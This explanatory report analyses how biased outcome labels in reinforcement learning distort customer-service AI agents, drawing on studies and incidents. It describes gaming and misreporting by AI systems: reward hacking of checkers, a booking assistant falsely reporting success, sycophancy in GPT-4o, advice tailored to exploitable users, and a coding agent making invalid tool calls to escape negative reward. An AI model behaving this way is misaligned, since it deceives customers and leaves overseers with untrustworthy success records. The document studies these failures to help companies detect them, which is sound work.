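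A company faces the same choice when it decides which survey scores to trust. If it keeps only the scores that customers enter in the chat window, hardly any will be linked to the wrong conversation, but it will have no scores from customers who closed the window before the survey appeared.

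## What training does with a biased reward

A company that compares two versions of its agent acts on the result once. Training compares behaviours at every update and makes the better-scoring ones a little more frequent. Over thousands of updates, scoring errors that favour different behaviours at different times largely cancel, but an error that always favours the same behaviour accumulates.

### Equal error rates slow learning down

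Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how label errors accumulate under GRPO, which scores several answers to one prompt and compares each with the group's average. In their simplest case every answer is right or wrong. The checker that scores the answers has the same sensitivity for all right answers and the same false-success rate for all wrong ones. If w is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, training changes it on average at the rate

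change in w = −η × (J / σ) × [w(1 − w)]²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. J is Youden's index. The average rewards of right and wrong answers differ by J, which is also why J shrank the recorded difference between two behaviours. GRPO divides this difference by σ, the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. The factor w(1 − w) appears once because the model needs both right and wrong answers to learn from comparing them, and again because probabilities near 0 or 1 are hard to change.

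Only J can be negative, so its sign determines whether training makes wrong answers more or less common. If J is above 0, wrong answers gradually disappear, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. Rad and colleagues estimate that a J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. If J is 0, training favors neither right nor wrong answers. If J is below 0, wrong answers become more common until the model gives almost nothing else.

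To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, to write Python programs. They ran each program against a set of tests and flipped some of the verdicts at random. Each training run made two passes through 10,239 problems, and the table gives averages over five runs.

| J | False-success rate | Missed successes | Solved at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 12.8% |
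| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The directions match the equation. Training stopped before any of the noisy runs had caught up with the clean one, so the prediction that they all reach the same end point is still unconfirmed.

False successes did more damage than missed successes at the same J, and the difference in σ may explain why. On a problem that the model nearly always fails, missed successes leave almost every reward at 0, so σ is small and the rare reward of 1 counts for a lot. False successes give some wrong answers a reward of 1, which makes σ larger. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the equation gives initial learning that is 2.3 times as fast with missed successes as with false successes. The order reverses on problems that the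 model usually solves, so false successes may not be the more damaging error for an agent that already resolves most conversations.

Experimental results don't always fit this pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of imperfect automated checkers. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers flipped 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. In another, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for accurate rewards. Researchers still disagree about why. One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems.

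A customer-service agent can't simply choose to resolve a problem. It chooses a behaviour, which resolves some share of conversations. Nor can a live service try several replies on one customer. But the same reasoning applies if engineers assign behaviours at random and compare each label with the average of a large batch. If b is the share of conversations in which the agent uses behaviour B,

change in b = η × (B's recorded success rate − A's) / σ × [b(1 − b)]²

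When the labels have the same error rates for both behaviours, the recorded difference is J times the true one, so training favours the better behaviour whenever J is positive. In the running example, A truly resolves 70% of conversations and B 55%, and J is 0.6. Training still shifts the agent towards A, as it would with perfect labels, but takes about 1.6 times as many steps.

### Unequal error rates can reverse it

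Suppose again that B's customers tend to give up silently, so that B's recorded success rate is 81% and A's is 72%. Training starts from an even mix of A and B.

| B's share of conversations | Recorded success rate | True resolution rate | J over all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76.5% | 62.5% | 0.36 |
| 75% | 78.8% | 58.8% | 0.27 |
| 90% | 80.1% | 56.5% | 0.23 |
| Nearly 100% | 81% | 55% | 0.20 |

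The recorded rate climbs at every step while the true rate falls. B's recorded rate is nine points higher than A's, the same lead A had when the error rates were equal. Training initially shifts towards B about 10% faster than it did towards A, because the recorded rewards vary less.

J over all conversations stays positive throughout training. But this overall J measures how well the label separates resolved from unresolved conversations, and training depends on how well the label separates A from B. Rad and colleagues' result holds only if a failure has the same chance of being labelled a success whichever behaviour led to it. Here that chance is 0.3 under A and 0.7 under B, so an engineer who measured the overall J before training, found 0.36 and relied on their result would wrongly expect slow progress towards A.

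Rad and colleagues let the error rates change during training, but at any one moment they still apply a single false-success rate to every wrong answer, so this would not fix the prediction.

### How false successes spread

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, let the errors depend on the response. They ask when false successes make up a growing share of all recorded successes. They divide responses into real successes, false successes and recorded failures. For each group they take the average direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make its responses more probable. Call these directions G for real successes, F for false successes and N for recorded failures. The false share grows if and only if

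(F − G) · (G − N) + q × |F − G|² > 0

where q is the current false share. The dot stands for a product that is positive when two directions broadly agree and negative when they oppose each other.

The first term describes how learning from real successes affects false ones. G − N is the direction that favours real successes over failures, and F − G is the direction that favours false successes over real ones. Suppose a confident tone is more common in real successes than in failures, and even more common in false successes. Training on real successes then makes the tone more common, and false successes increase with it. Moya and colleagues call this leakage. Leakage can also be negative, in which case learning from real successes suppresses false ones.

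The second term, called hack bias, is never negative. False successes earn the same reward as real ones, so training moves the model towards whatever distinguishes the false ones, in proportion to their share.

In the A and B example the model can adjust only one thing, B's share of conversations. Each direction is therefore a single number: B's share of the group minus its share of all conversations. These are the values for an even mix:

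| | Equal error rates | B's customers give up silently |
|---|---|---|
| B's share of real successes | 44% | 44% |
| B's share of false successes | 60% | 78% |
| B's share of recorded failures | 57% | 40% |
| False share of recorded successes (q) | 17% | 26% |
| Leakage | −0.0207 | +0.0121 |
| Hack bias | +0.0043 | +0.0302 |
| Sum | −0.0164 | +0.0423 |

When error rates are equal, B accounts for a larger share of the recorded failures than of the real successes. Learning to avoid failures therefore reduces the use of B, and this effect outweighs the hack bias. When the software records most of B's failures as successes, training doesn't learn to avoid them. B then accounts for only 40% of recorded failures, and both terms increase its use.

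The second term creates a feedback loop. As the false share grows, so does the hack bias, which makes the false share grow further. The feedback weakens once false and real successes come from the same behaviour. In the A and B run, the false share rises from 26% to 39% and stops there because by then the agent uses B almost every time.

The agent can solve more problems even as the false share grows, if recorded successes increase fast enough. Moya and colleagues simulated simple models with different false shares at the start. Real successes kept rising when the initial share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%.

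They also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a string according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which those two were right and the rest wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers taught the model a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the checker would reject. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning with GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. Because the researchers planted the shortcut and taught the model to use it, the experiment shows how far this kind of exploitation can go but provides little evidence about how often it starts.

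### Experiments with random and systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They call an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is right, so its rate stays constant during training. A systematic error depends on what the answer contains, so its rate can change as the model learns. B's silent failures are systematic, and the false-success rate for all conversations rises from 0.54 to 0.70 over the A and B run.

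Egashira and colleagues trained two models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that had the right answers and made one kind of error at a time. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. Systematically marking correct answers wrong also caused delays, even when the checker rejected every answer in English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other got past the language detector by inserting repetitive words.

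Systematic false successes did lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still reasoned mostly correctly, but nearly every answer now earned the reward, so the model had little left to learn from. When the word was "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with accurate rewards.

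Egashira and colleagues tried many short phrases as triggers and found that the effect depended mostly on how often the model already used the phrase and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Common phrases led to collapse if they went with worse answers and to a plateau if they went with better ones. Rare phrases that went with worse answers tended to disappear. Behaviour B resembles the common phrases that went with worse answers, since the agent starts by using it half the time and it resolves fewer conversations than average. The damage is smaller because B still resolves 55% of conversations.

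The checker's error rate at the start of training was a poor predictor of the results. In one test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a set margin above or below the true value. In another, it accepted them on only one side, which halved the range of accepted errors. Training still gave worse results with the one-sided checker, apparently because it steadily pushed the model's answers away from the true value in one direction.

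Real errors often lie between these extremes. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong answer keys, which reward the same mistake every time a question comes up. A similar error would occur in customer service if staff always closed a product's cases under the wrong code. Models trained with truly wrong keys did 8–10% worse on mathematics than those trained with correct ones. Earlier work had suggested that models could learn well from entirely wrong keys, but Zhu and Kang found correct answers mixed into those keys. In a task that turns questions into database queries, human annotation errors lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

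Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, are more optimistic about random errors. They trained models to write short programs and, with a set probability, reversed the test results for all the answers to a problem at once. Reversing the results for 20% of these groups, which makes J 0.6, lowered scores by less than one point on average, although the loss could be almost three points given the uncertainty. They then replaced the tests with language models that judged whether the code would pass. The best score fell from 0.900 to 0.871 with a large judge and to 0.704 with a small one. These are single runs, and the judges differed in how often they erred as well as in the kinds of errors they made.

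None of these experiments involved customer service. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. The argument that customer-service labels would have the same effect is based on the arithmetic, which does not depend on the subject of the conversation.

### What a reward model adds

A reward model's predictions work like averages over similar conversations. If the software labelled 72 of 100 similar conversations as resolved, the model will predict about 0.72 for the next one. Averaging removes most of the chance variation in single labels. With equal error rates, an ideal reward model ranks replies correctly but multiplies the differences between their scores by J.

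With unequal error rates, the reward model predicts 0.72 for A and 0.81 for B, so training rewards whatever distinguishes B from A. Both predictions are accurate for the label, so an engineer who tested the reward model on held-out labels would find nothing wrong. The error can also spread to new replies. If B's conversations typically end with a brisk closing line, the reward model may give a higher score to any reply with such a line, including one that otherwise follows A.

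*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on ratings of chatbot replies and tested how often they scored the better of two replies higher. With 25% of the ratings replaced with random ones, the models did so 80.4% of the time. This fell to 75.7% with half the ratings replaced, 72.2% with three-quarters replaced, and 53.2%, close to chance, when all the ratings were random. Shifting all the ratings in the same direction made almost no difference, because a comparison between two replies depends only on the gap between their scores.

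An error that favours one kind of reply does change the gap in reward between replies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula that converts the share of raters who prefer one reply into a difference in reward. If a bias raises that share from 50% to 60% for two equally good replies, the ideal reward model gives the favoured reply an extra 0.41, the natural logarithm of 60/40.

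*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested whether such a bias reaches the trained model. The researchers built preference data in which raters' choices favoured a bias, trained a reward model on it, and used that reward model to train models that initially had no such tendency. The share of biased replies rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3-4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama-3.2-3B. As a check, the researchers also used a separate, trusted reward model to pick each original model's best replies. Picking from 16 replies instead of 4 slightly lowered the share of biased ones, so a real link between bias and quality does not explain the increase.

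### More data, stronger optimisation and a penalty for change

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate what more data can fix from what it can't. For a basic policy-gradient method that averages over K conversations, they prove that

expected squared error of the update = variance / K + (bias in the update)²

More conversations shrink the first part but not the second. If every behaviour receives the same undeserved bonus, the update is unbiased, because training responds only to differences in reward. When misclassification rates are equal across behaviours, the reward is the true signal scaled down by J, plus such a bonus and random noise, so more data helps training find the better behaviour. When the rates differ, more data makes training commit the same mistake more consistently, as a larger sample did in the comparison of A and B.

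Stronger optimisation, through more or larger steps, also moves the agent further toward whatever behaviour the labels favour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) makes this point about models that learn to agree with their users. Optimisation can amplify this tendency, but the tendency must come from a bias in the learned reward.

With a learned reward, the damage may come late in training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by using a fixed reward model, called the gold model, as a stand-in for the truth. As training moved the language model further from its starting point, the score it was trained on kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell. An agent that still has real improvements to make could likewise become more helpful before it becomes better at ending conversations. The A and B run has no peak because the only change available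 is for the worse.

Engineers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. They usually measure the distance by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same responses. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the standard formula for the best trade-off between reward and penalty. Applied to two behaviours, it becomes

new ratio of B to A = starting ratio × e^((B's recorded rate − A's) / β)

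where β is the strength of the penalty. For the running example, starting from an even mix, the formula gives these true resolution rates:

| Penalty strength (β) | Accurate labels | Equal error rates | B's customers give up silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% | 55% |
| 0.03 | 69.9% | 69.3% | 55.7% |
| 0.09 | 67.6% | 66.0% | 59.0% |
| 0.3 | 64.3% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| Too strong to allow any change | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

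The penalty limits the harm from a biased label, but it also limits useful learning. With a penalty, random errors affect the final result as well as the speed of training. When the penalty is 0.09, training on labels with equal error rates ends at 66.0% instead of 67.6%, however long it continues. Rad and colleagues also find that the final result depends on J when there is a penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a last-resort hedge because it doesn't correct the faulty reward.

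The formula also implies that a penalty preserves the starting model's balance between right and wrong answers that earn the same reward. Li and colleagues found that actual training can shift this balance in either direction, because a model uses the same parameters for every prompt. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. At the start, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. When the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, the share fell to 2.5%, because training on the problems that rejected an answer made that answer less likely on every problem. When the accepted wrong answer was the same for all 64, the share averaged 16% at the end but varied widely between runs, and a larger learning rate raised it above 70%.

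In the first of these cases, a strong penalty stopped the model from unlearning the scattered wrong answers, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. If customer-service training works the same way, a labelling fault confined to one product may partly correct itself, as long as the same behaviour is labelled a failure in conversations about other products. A rule that counts silence as success applies to every product, so training on other conversations would not correct an agent that makes customers stop replying.

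## Behaviours that mislabelled outcomes teach

An agent can raise its recorded success rate by solving more problems or by getting more of its failures recorded as successes, which may be much easier. Suppose an agent truly resolves 60% of conversations, and in a quarter of its failures the customer leaves without complaining. With the labelling errors from the earlier example, which make a failure more likely to be recorded as a success when the customer doesn't complain, its recorded rate is 66%. If a new closing line raised the share of failures without a complaint from a quarter to half, the recorded rate would rise to 74%. To gain the same eight points by solving more problems, the agent would have to resolve 13 more conversations in every hundred.

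Other labelling rules allow similar shortcuts. One can find them by asking what the agent could do to change the label without changing the true outcome. In the table, "observed" means a company saw the behaviour in a system serving real users, "experiment" means researchers produced it offline or with simulated users, and "predicted" means it follows from the rule but has no direct evidence.

| Behaviour | Labelling rule that rewards it | Evidence |
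|---|---|---|
| Ending the conversation early or discouraging a reply | Silence counts as success | Ending early observed in a general chatbot with a different reward; users writing less in an experiment |
| Wording questions so that "yes" passes for praise | An affirmative reply confirms a resolution | Predicted |
| Telling customers what they want to hear | Customers confirm or rate an answer before they can check it | Observed in ChatGPT; false booking confirmations in an experiment |
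| Sending customers to another channel, or back later | Only a prompt return to the same conversation cancels a resolution | Predicted |
| Keeping or transferring hard cases | Credit after a transfer depends on the company's rule | Predicted |
| Avoiding work that could be scored | Mistakes cost something and omissions don't | Observed in a coding agent; evasive answers from a customer-service agent in an experiment |
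| Leaving no label | The company discards conversations without a usable label | Observed in a coding agent |

No published case appears to show a deployed customer-service agent learning any of these behaviours from outcome labels. The observed cases come from two general chatbots and a coding agent, whose rewards differ from those in customer service.

### Ending the conversation

If silence counts as success, training rewards anything that makes a dissatisfied customer less likely to write again. The agent can skip asking whether the fix worked, say goodbye right after answering, or adopt a tone that discourages further questions. Good service sometimes looks the same, because a customer whose problem is solved doesn't want more questions. The starting model therefore already does these things some of the time, and training can make them more frequent.

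A Meta chatbot learned to say goodbye when it was trained to write messages that users would mark with a heart. Users of Meta AI, the company's general-purpose assistant, can press and hold a message to add a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which messages would get one. Only about 0.1% of messages do, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in their million training examples. Users often gave a heart to close a conversation warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one.

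The researchers then trained three versions of a chat model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on the predicted heart. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from live users | Replies containing "bye" | Average helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
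| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye in every turn, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", mostly when the user's message was unclear. The helpfulness scores come from a separate reward model trained on annotators' judgements. According to the paper's introduction, helpfulness and safety were maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop.

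The goodbyes probably contributed little to the rise in hearts. If the extra goodbyes received hearts at twice the average rate, they would account for about two percentage points of the 28% increase. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone. Training still almost quadrupled the share of replies with a goodbye, so a behaviour can become much more common even if it adds little to the score.

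The reward model had also passed a test before the researchers trained on it. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts from live users. But none of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, so the test couldn't show what that training would do.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a later report from Meta, found similar problems with thumbs-up ratings of chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. They also tended to give it to a concrete answer rather than to the clarifying questions that came before, so a model trained to predict the thumbs-up preferred wordy answers over clarifying questions. Nie and colleagues concluded that such signals were unsuitable as a direct reward for reinforcement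 learning, and used them only to help choose training examples.

A chatbot that has said goodbye once may also repeat it partly because the word is already in the conversation. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, yet the average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier turns.

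Customer-service training could reward ending conversations early more than Meta's training did. Few users give a heart, whereas a conversation can be assumed resolved as soon as the customer stops writing. But a customer with an unsolved problem has a stronger reason to keep writing after the agent says goodbye than someone chatting for fun, so it is unclear how far the behaviour would spread.

An agent can also keep a customer talking but get her to say less. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied this with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. They generated several candidate replies at each turn, chose among them according to predicted user behaviour, and let a simulated user respond. Choosing only for agreement gave 95% of the improvement in predicted retention that a mixture of 26 signals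 gave. But choosing for signals of this kind made the simulated users write shorter messages and show fewer signs of distress. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as users disclosing less, not feeling better.

A customer who writes less gives a classifier fewer complaints to detect. Rewarding long messages doesn't solve this problem, because when Zhu and colleagues chose replies solely to get longer messages from simulated users, those users ruminated and showed more signs of distress.

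### Getting a "yes"

Rewarding an agent for confirmed resolutions encourages it to ask questions that customers will answer with "yes" or "ok" whether or not it has helped them. After an uncertain answer, it might add "Shall I explain the next step? Is that what you were looking for?" A customer who wants the next step says "yes please", and a classifier may label this as praise, as one did in Intercom's test.

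No published work shows an agent learning to ask such questions. To learn this, an agent would need only some variation in its wording during training and a classifier that sometimes misreads the reply.

The classifier's measured error rate might then stop being valid. Intercom published its test in September 2025, before it moved Fin to Apex. If training makes ambiguous questions more common, the share of false confirmations will rise even though the classifier hasn't changed. This would make the labels that companies have most reason to trust less accurate.

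### Telling customers what they want to hear

A customer who confirms a resolution or rates a conversation straight away is judging how the answer sounded. Training on these labels rewards agreement, reassurance and promises, whether or not they are justified.

OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT partly for this reason. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting such behaviour.

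OpenAI released the update after its offline evaluations looked good and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Because the update combined several changes, the case doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings alone.

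An experiment with a simulated booking assistant isolates the effect of feedback and is closer to customer service. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B, a small language model, on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error.

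After training, the assistant often falsely claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it questioned whether the user should travel at all, for example because of the weather, or asked for more details as if it had never tried to book. A customer can thank the assistant for a false confirmation before finding out that the booking failed, just as they can for a promised refund that nobody has issued.

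Williams and colleagues then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings but steered more users away from making them, which is harder to detect. In a separate therapy-like setting, 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful advice. The model learned to recognize those users and gave harmful advice only to them. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no worse than before training.

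These experiments had no real users, and the researchers chose settings in which they expected feedback to go wrong. The results show that a model can learn to find and exploit such feedback, but not how often customers give it. They also suggest that if a small group of customers reliably accepts false reassurance, a customer-service agent could learn to give it to them while treating everyone else well, and its average quality would hardly change.

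An agent can also please customers at the company's expense. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe a service agent that keeps a memory of past actions and their satisfaction scores. Refunds have high scores in that memory, so the agent begins to offer refunds nobody requested. The researchers tested leading models of the time on 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, with invented histories in memory. In over 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had scored well even though they harmed the user or the company.

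In these tests, the models learned from records without changes to their parameters. A company that gives its agent a searchable history of "successful" conversations could therefore have the same problem, even if it never uses outcome labels as a training reward.

### Changing where and when customers return

A customer's return cancels a recorded resolution only if the system links it to the original chat within the waiting period. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations and fails in 400, but the system initially records all 400 as resolved. Half of those 400 customers would normally return to the same chat within the waiting period, and the agent would lose credit for their conversations. If the agent gets 100 of these returning customers to phone instead, and the company doesn't match calls to chats, the agent's recorded success rate rises from 80% to 90%.

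Some of the agent's replies will happen to end with "if this continues, please call us", and those replies will keep their "resolved" labels more often. Training would then make the sentence more common, even if the agent has no information about which systems the company has linked. Promises that extend beyond the waiting period could spread in the same way.

This is only a prediction, and it would be difficult to confirm from transcripts because some problems do require a phone call and some refunds do take five days. A reviewer who read one conversation at a time might find nothing wrong. The evidence would be an increase in such advice for problems that had not changed, together with more calls from customers whose chats the company had counted as resolved.

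### Keeping or transferring hard cases

How the agent learns to handle hard cases depends on the reward for transferring the customer. If the company rewards containment, a transfer gets no reward, while an attempt to help gets one whenever the customer gives up or happens to be satisfied. The agent therefore learns to keep every customer, including those only a person can help. If the company credits the agent with the final outcome whoever achieves it, the agent learns to transfer even customers it could have helped itself.

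Companies may also leave transferred conversations out of the training data, which can encourage transfers. An omitted transfer doesn't change the model, just as if it had scored exactly the baseline, whereas an attempt that scores below the baseline makes further attempts less likely. Suppose the agent's average recorded success rate is 75%, but only 40% for disputed charges. If training uses 75% as the baseline for all conversations, attempts at disputes score 35 points below it on average, and the agent gradually stops making them. Using a separate baseline of 40% for disputes removes this effect.

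Under any of these rules, a company's recorded success rate could rise without the agent getting better at solving problems. This prediction is based on how the reward is calculated. Nubank's team warned about this effect on satisfaction scores but did not report an agent that had learned to exploit it.

### Avoiding work and leaving no label

The clearest observed cases come from Composer, a coding agent that Cursor trains on live use. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor turns users' responses to the current version into rewards and uses them to update the model, sometimes releasing a new version after only five hours.

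Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. At first, Cursor discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor removed the incentive by counting invalid calls as failures. Leaving transfers out of the data creates the same incentive.

Composer also learned to avoid risky work by asking clarifying questions instead of making difficult edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. A good agent should ask when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

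Cursor's Composer began asking more questions because its reward made asking a safe alternative to editing. Meta's chatbot came to ask half as many as before because users rarely gave hearts to messages that ended with a question. Whether an agent asks too much or too little therefore depends on the details of its reward, and a company can't assume its agent will make the same mistake as someone else's.

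Two predicted behaviours would let a customer-service agent keep bad outcomes from being recorded. If a company excludes from training any conversation with an unanswered clarifying question, the agent could ask a difficult customer for an order number, two dates and a photograph. Some customers would give up, and the agent would avoid a recorded failure. If the company surveys only longer exchanges, the agent could keep conversations short with customers who seem likely to give a bad score.

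Stoianov and colleagues found something similar in an experiment with a customer-service agent for a referral programme, although language-model judges, not customers, supplied the reward. They trained one version of the agent only on factual precision, meaning how well the evidence the agent had looked up supported the claims in its reply. They compared it with a version that was also rewarded for covering verified facts from a human employee's answer.

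| | Precision only | Precision and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers flagged for hallucination | 24.8% | 32.5% |
| Responses that addressed the customer's need | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Conversations that received a text answer | 77.6% | 81.2% |

The agent trained on precision made fewer unsupported claims but was less useful. Stoianov and colleagues explain that an agent can avoid such claims by replying briefly, leaving parts of the request unanswered or deferring to a person. They had partly anticipated this and rewarded a transfer only if simple checks suggested it was justified, for example because the customer had asked for a person.

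Even with coverage added to the reward, early versions of the agent almost stopped consulting the knowledge base and answered from memorized patterns. Stoianov and colleagues had to add a separate reward for finding the relevant sections.

### Staff paid by recorded outcomes

Call-centre employees have exploited outcome measures too. In 2005 New York's attorney general investigated AOL, an internet provider, after about 300 complaints from customers who had trouble cancelling. AOL paid its telephone staff bonuses for "saving" callers who wanted to cancel, and expected them to save a minimum share. Some employees ignored cancellation requests or made cancelling very difficult, so AOL kept customers who had clearly asked to leave. The company agreed to pay $1.25 million and to stop tying bonuses to a minimum quota.

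A "save" resembles an assumed resolution in that AOL counted keeping the customer as a success, whatever she wanted. The comparison is limited because AOL's staff knew how they earned their bonuses and could decide to cheat, while a model can learn the behaviour without knowing the rule. Some employees will also refuse to mistreat a customer for a bonus, but a change in a model's behaviour affects every conversation it handles. The case shows that a payment rule can produce such conduct, but not how common it is among call-centre staff.

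### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more opportunities to cheat, but argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object if the agent doesn't help. Each attempt to exploit the reward therefore works like a bug report that the company can use to improve its training.

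Cursor's results give this some support. In A/B tests, live training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The company also found and corrected both exploits it describes. At Meta, replies from one version of a character chatbot scored higher on a reward model than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual range, but in a live test one measure of how much people used the chatbot fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues took this as a sign that training had exploited errors in the reward model.

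But live users don't always expose the problem. They gave more hearts to the Meta AI version that said goodbye too often, and the researchers found the goodbyes by examining its replies. Users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o, and the company recognized its mistake only after a full release. Jackson and colleagues' argument that a higher reward means a better model also depends on the reward capturing what users want, which a company with faulty outcome labels can't assume.

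Programmers can also notice bad work more easily than most users, because they can read and run the code. Composer usually gets their feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A customer can't check the billing system to see whether anyone has issued her refund, and a later complaint may never be linked to the conversation that caused it.

Cursor's argument is weakest for customers who leave silently. In the running example, behaviour A has 300 failures and 225 complaints in 1,000 conversations, while behaviour B, whose customers tend to give up silently, has 450 failures and about 113 complaints. If training moves the agent from A to B, failures rise by half while complaints fall by half. A company that treated complaints as its bug reports would conclude that the agent had improved.

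## Measuring label errors with audits

If a company's complaints fall by half while its failures rise by half, the company will not find those failures in its training logs. Moya and colleagues prove this for a log of everything training produces, including every conversation, reply and label, the model's parameters and each update. They assume that the labelling rule stays fixed and never marks a real success as a failure.

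### Identical logs, different outcomes

Two companies could start with the same model, serve the same customers and use the same labelling rule, yet every recorded success could be real at one company and some could be false at the other. If both training runs also make the same random choices, the first customer sends both companies the same message, the model gives the same reply, and the rule attaches the same label, so training makes the same update. The next conversation then starts from the same model and goes the same way, so the logs stay identical however long training continues. An alarm that uses only the logs must go off at both companies or at neither, so its chance of detecting false successes equals its chance of a false alarm.

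Engineers can know that some recorded successes are false without knowing which ones. Suppose the recorded successes come from both brisk and patient replies, but only one kind solved the customers' problems. The logs look the same whichever kind it was. An adjustment that makes brisk replies rarer removes false successes if the patient replies worked, but real successes if the brisk ones did. More labels from the same rule can't show which kind worked. A penalty for moving away from the starting model can't either, because engineers calculate it without knowing any true outcomes.

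The proof rules out any method that works whatever the true outcomes are, but it doesn't show that every monitor fails. For instance, an engineer who knows the returns policy can see that a reply misstates it.

A company also has records that the proof leaves out. The billing system shows whether anyone issued Maria's refund, and cancellations and later contacts depend partly on whether the customer's problem was solved. The proof assumes that incoming messages don't depend on earlier outcomes, but a customer with an unsolved problem may well write again. These records are still incomplete evidence, because a customer who cancels may have found a cheaper supplier, and one who gives up on her failing internet connection may leave no record. To learn how often the labels are wrong, someone has to check individual conversations.

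### Choosing and judging the conversations

An audit is a careful check of the true outcome for a sample of conversations. Medical researchers do something similar when they compare a quick test with a definitive one. *Protocol for determining the diagnostic validity of physical examination maneuvers* lists four criteria for such studies. The patients must be typical of those the quick test is for, its result must not affect who gets the definitive test, the definitive test must be appropriate, and the people interpreting one result must not know the other.

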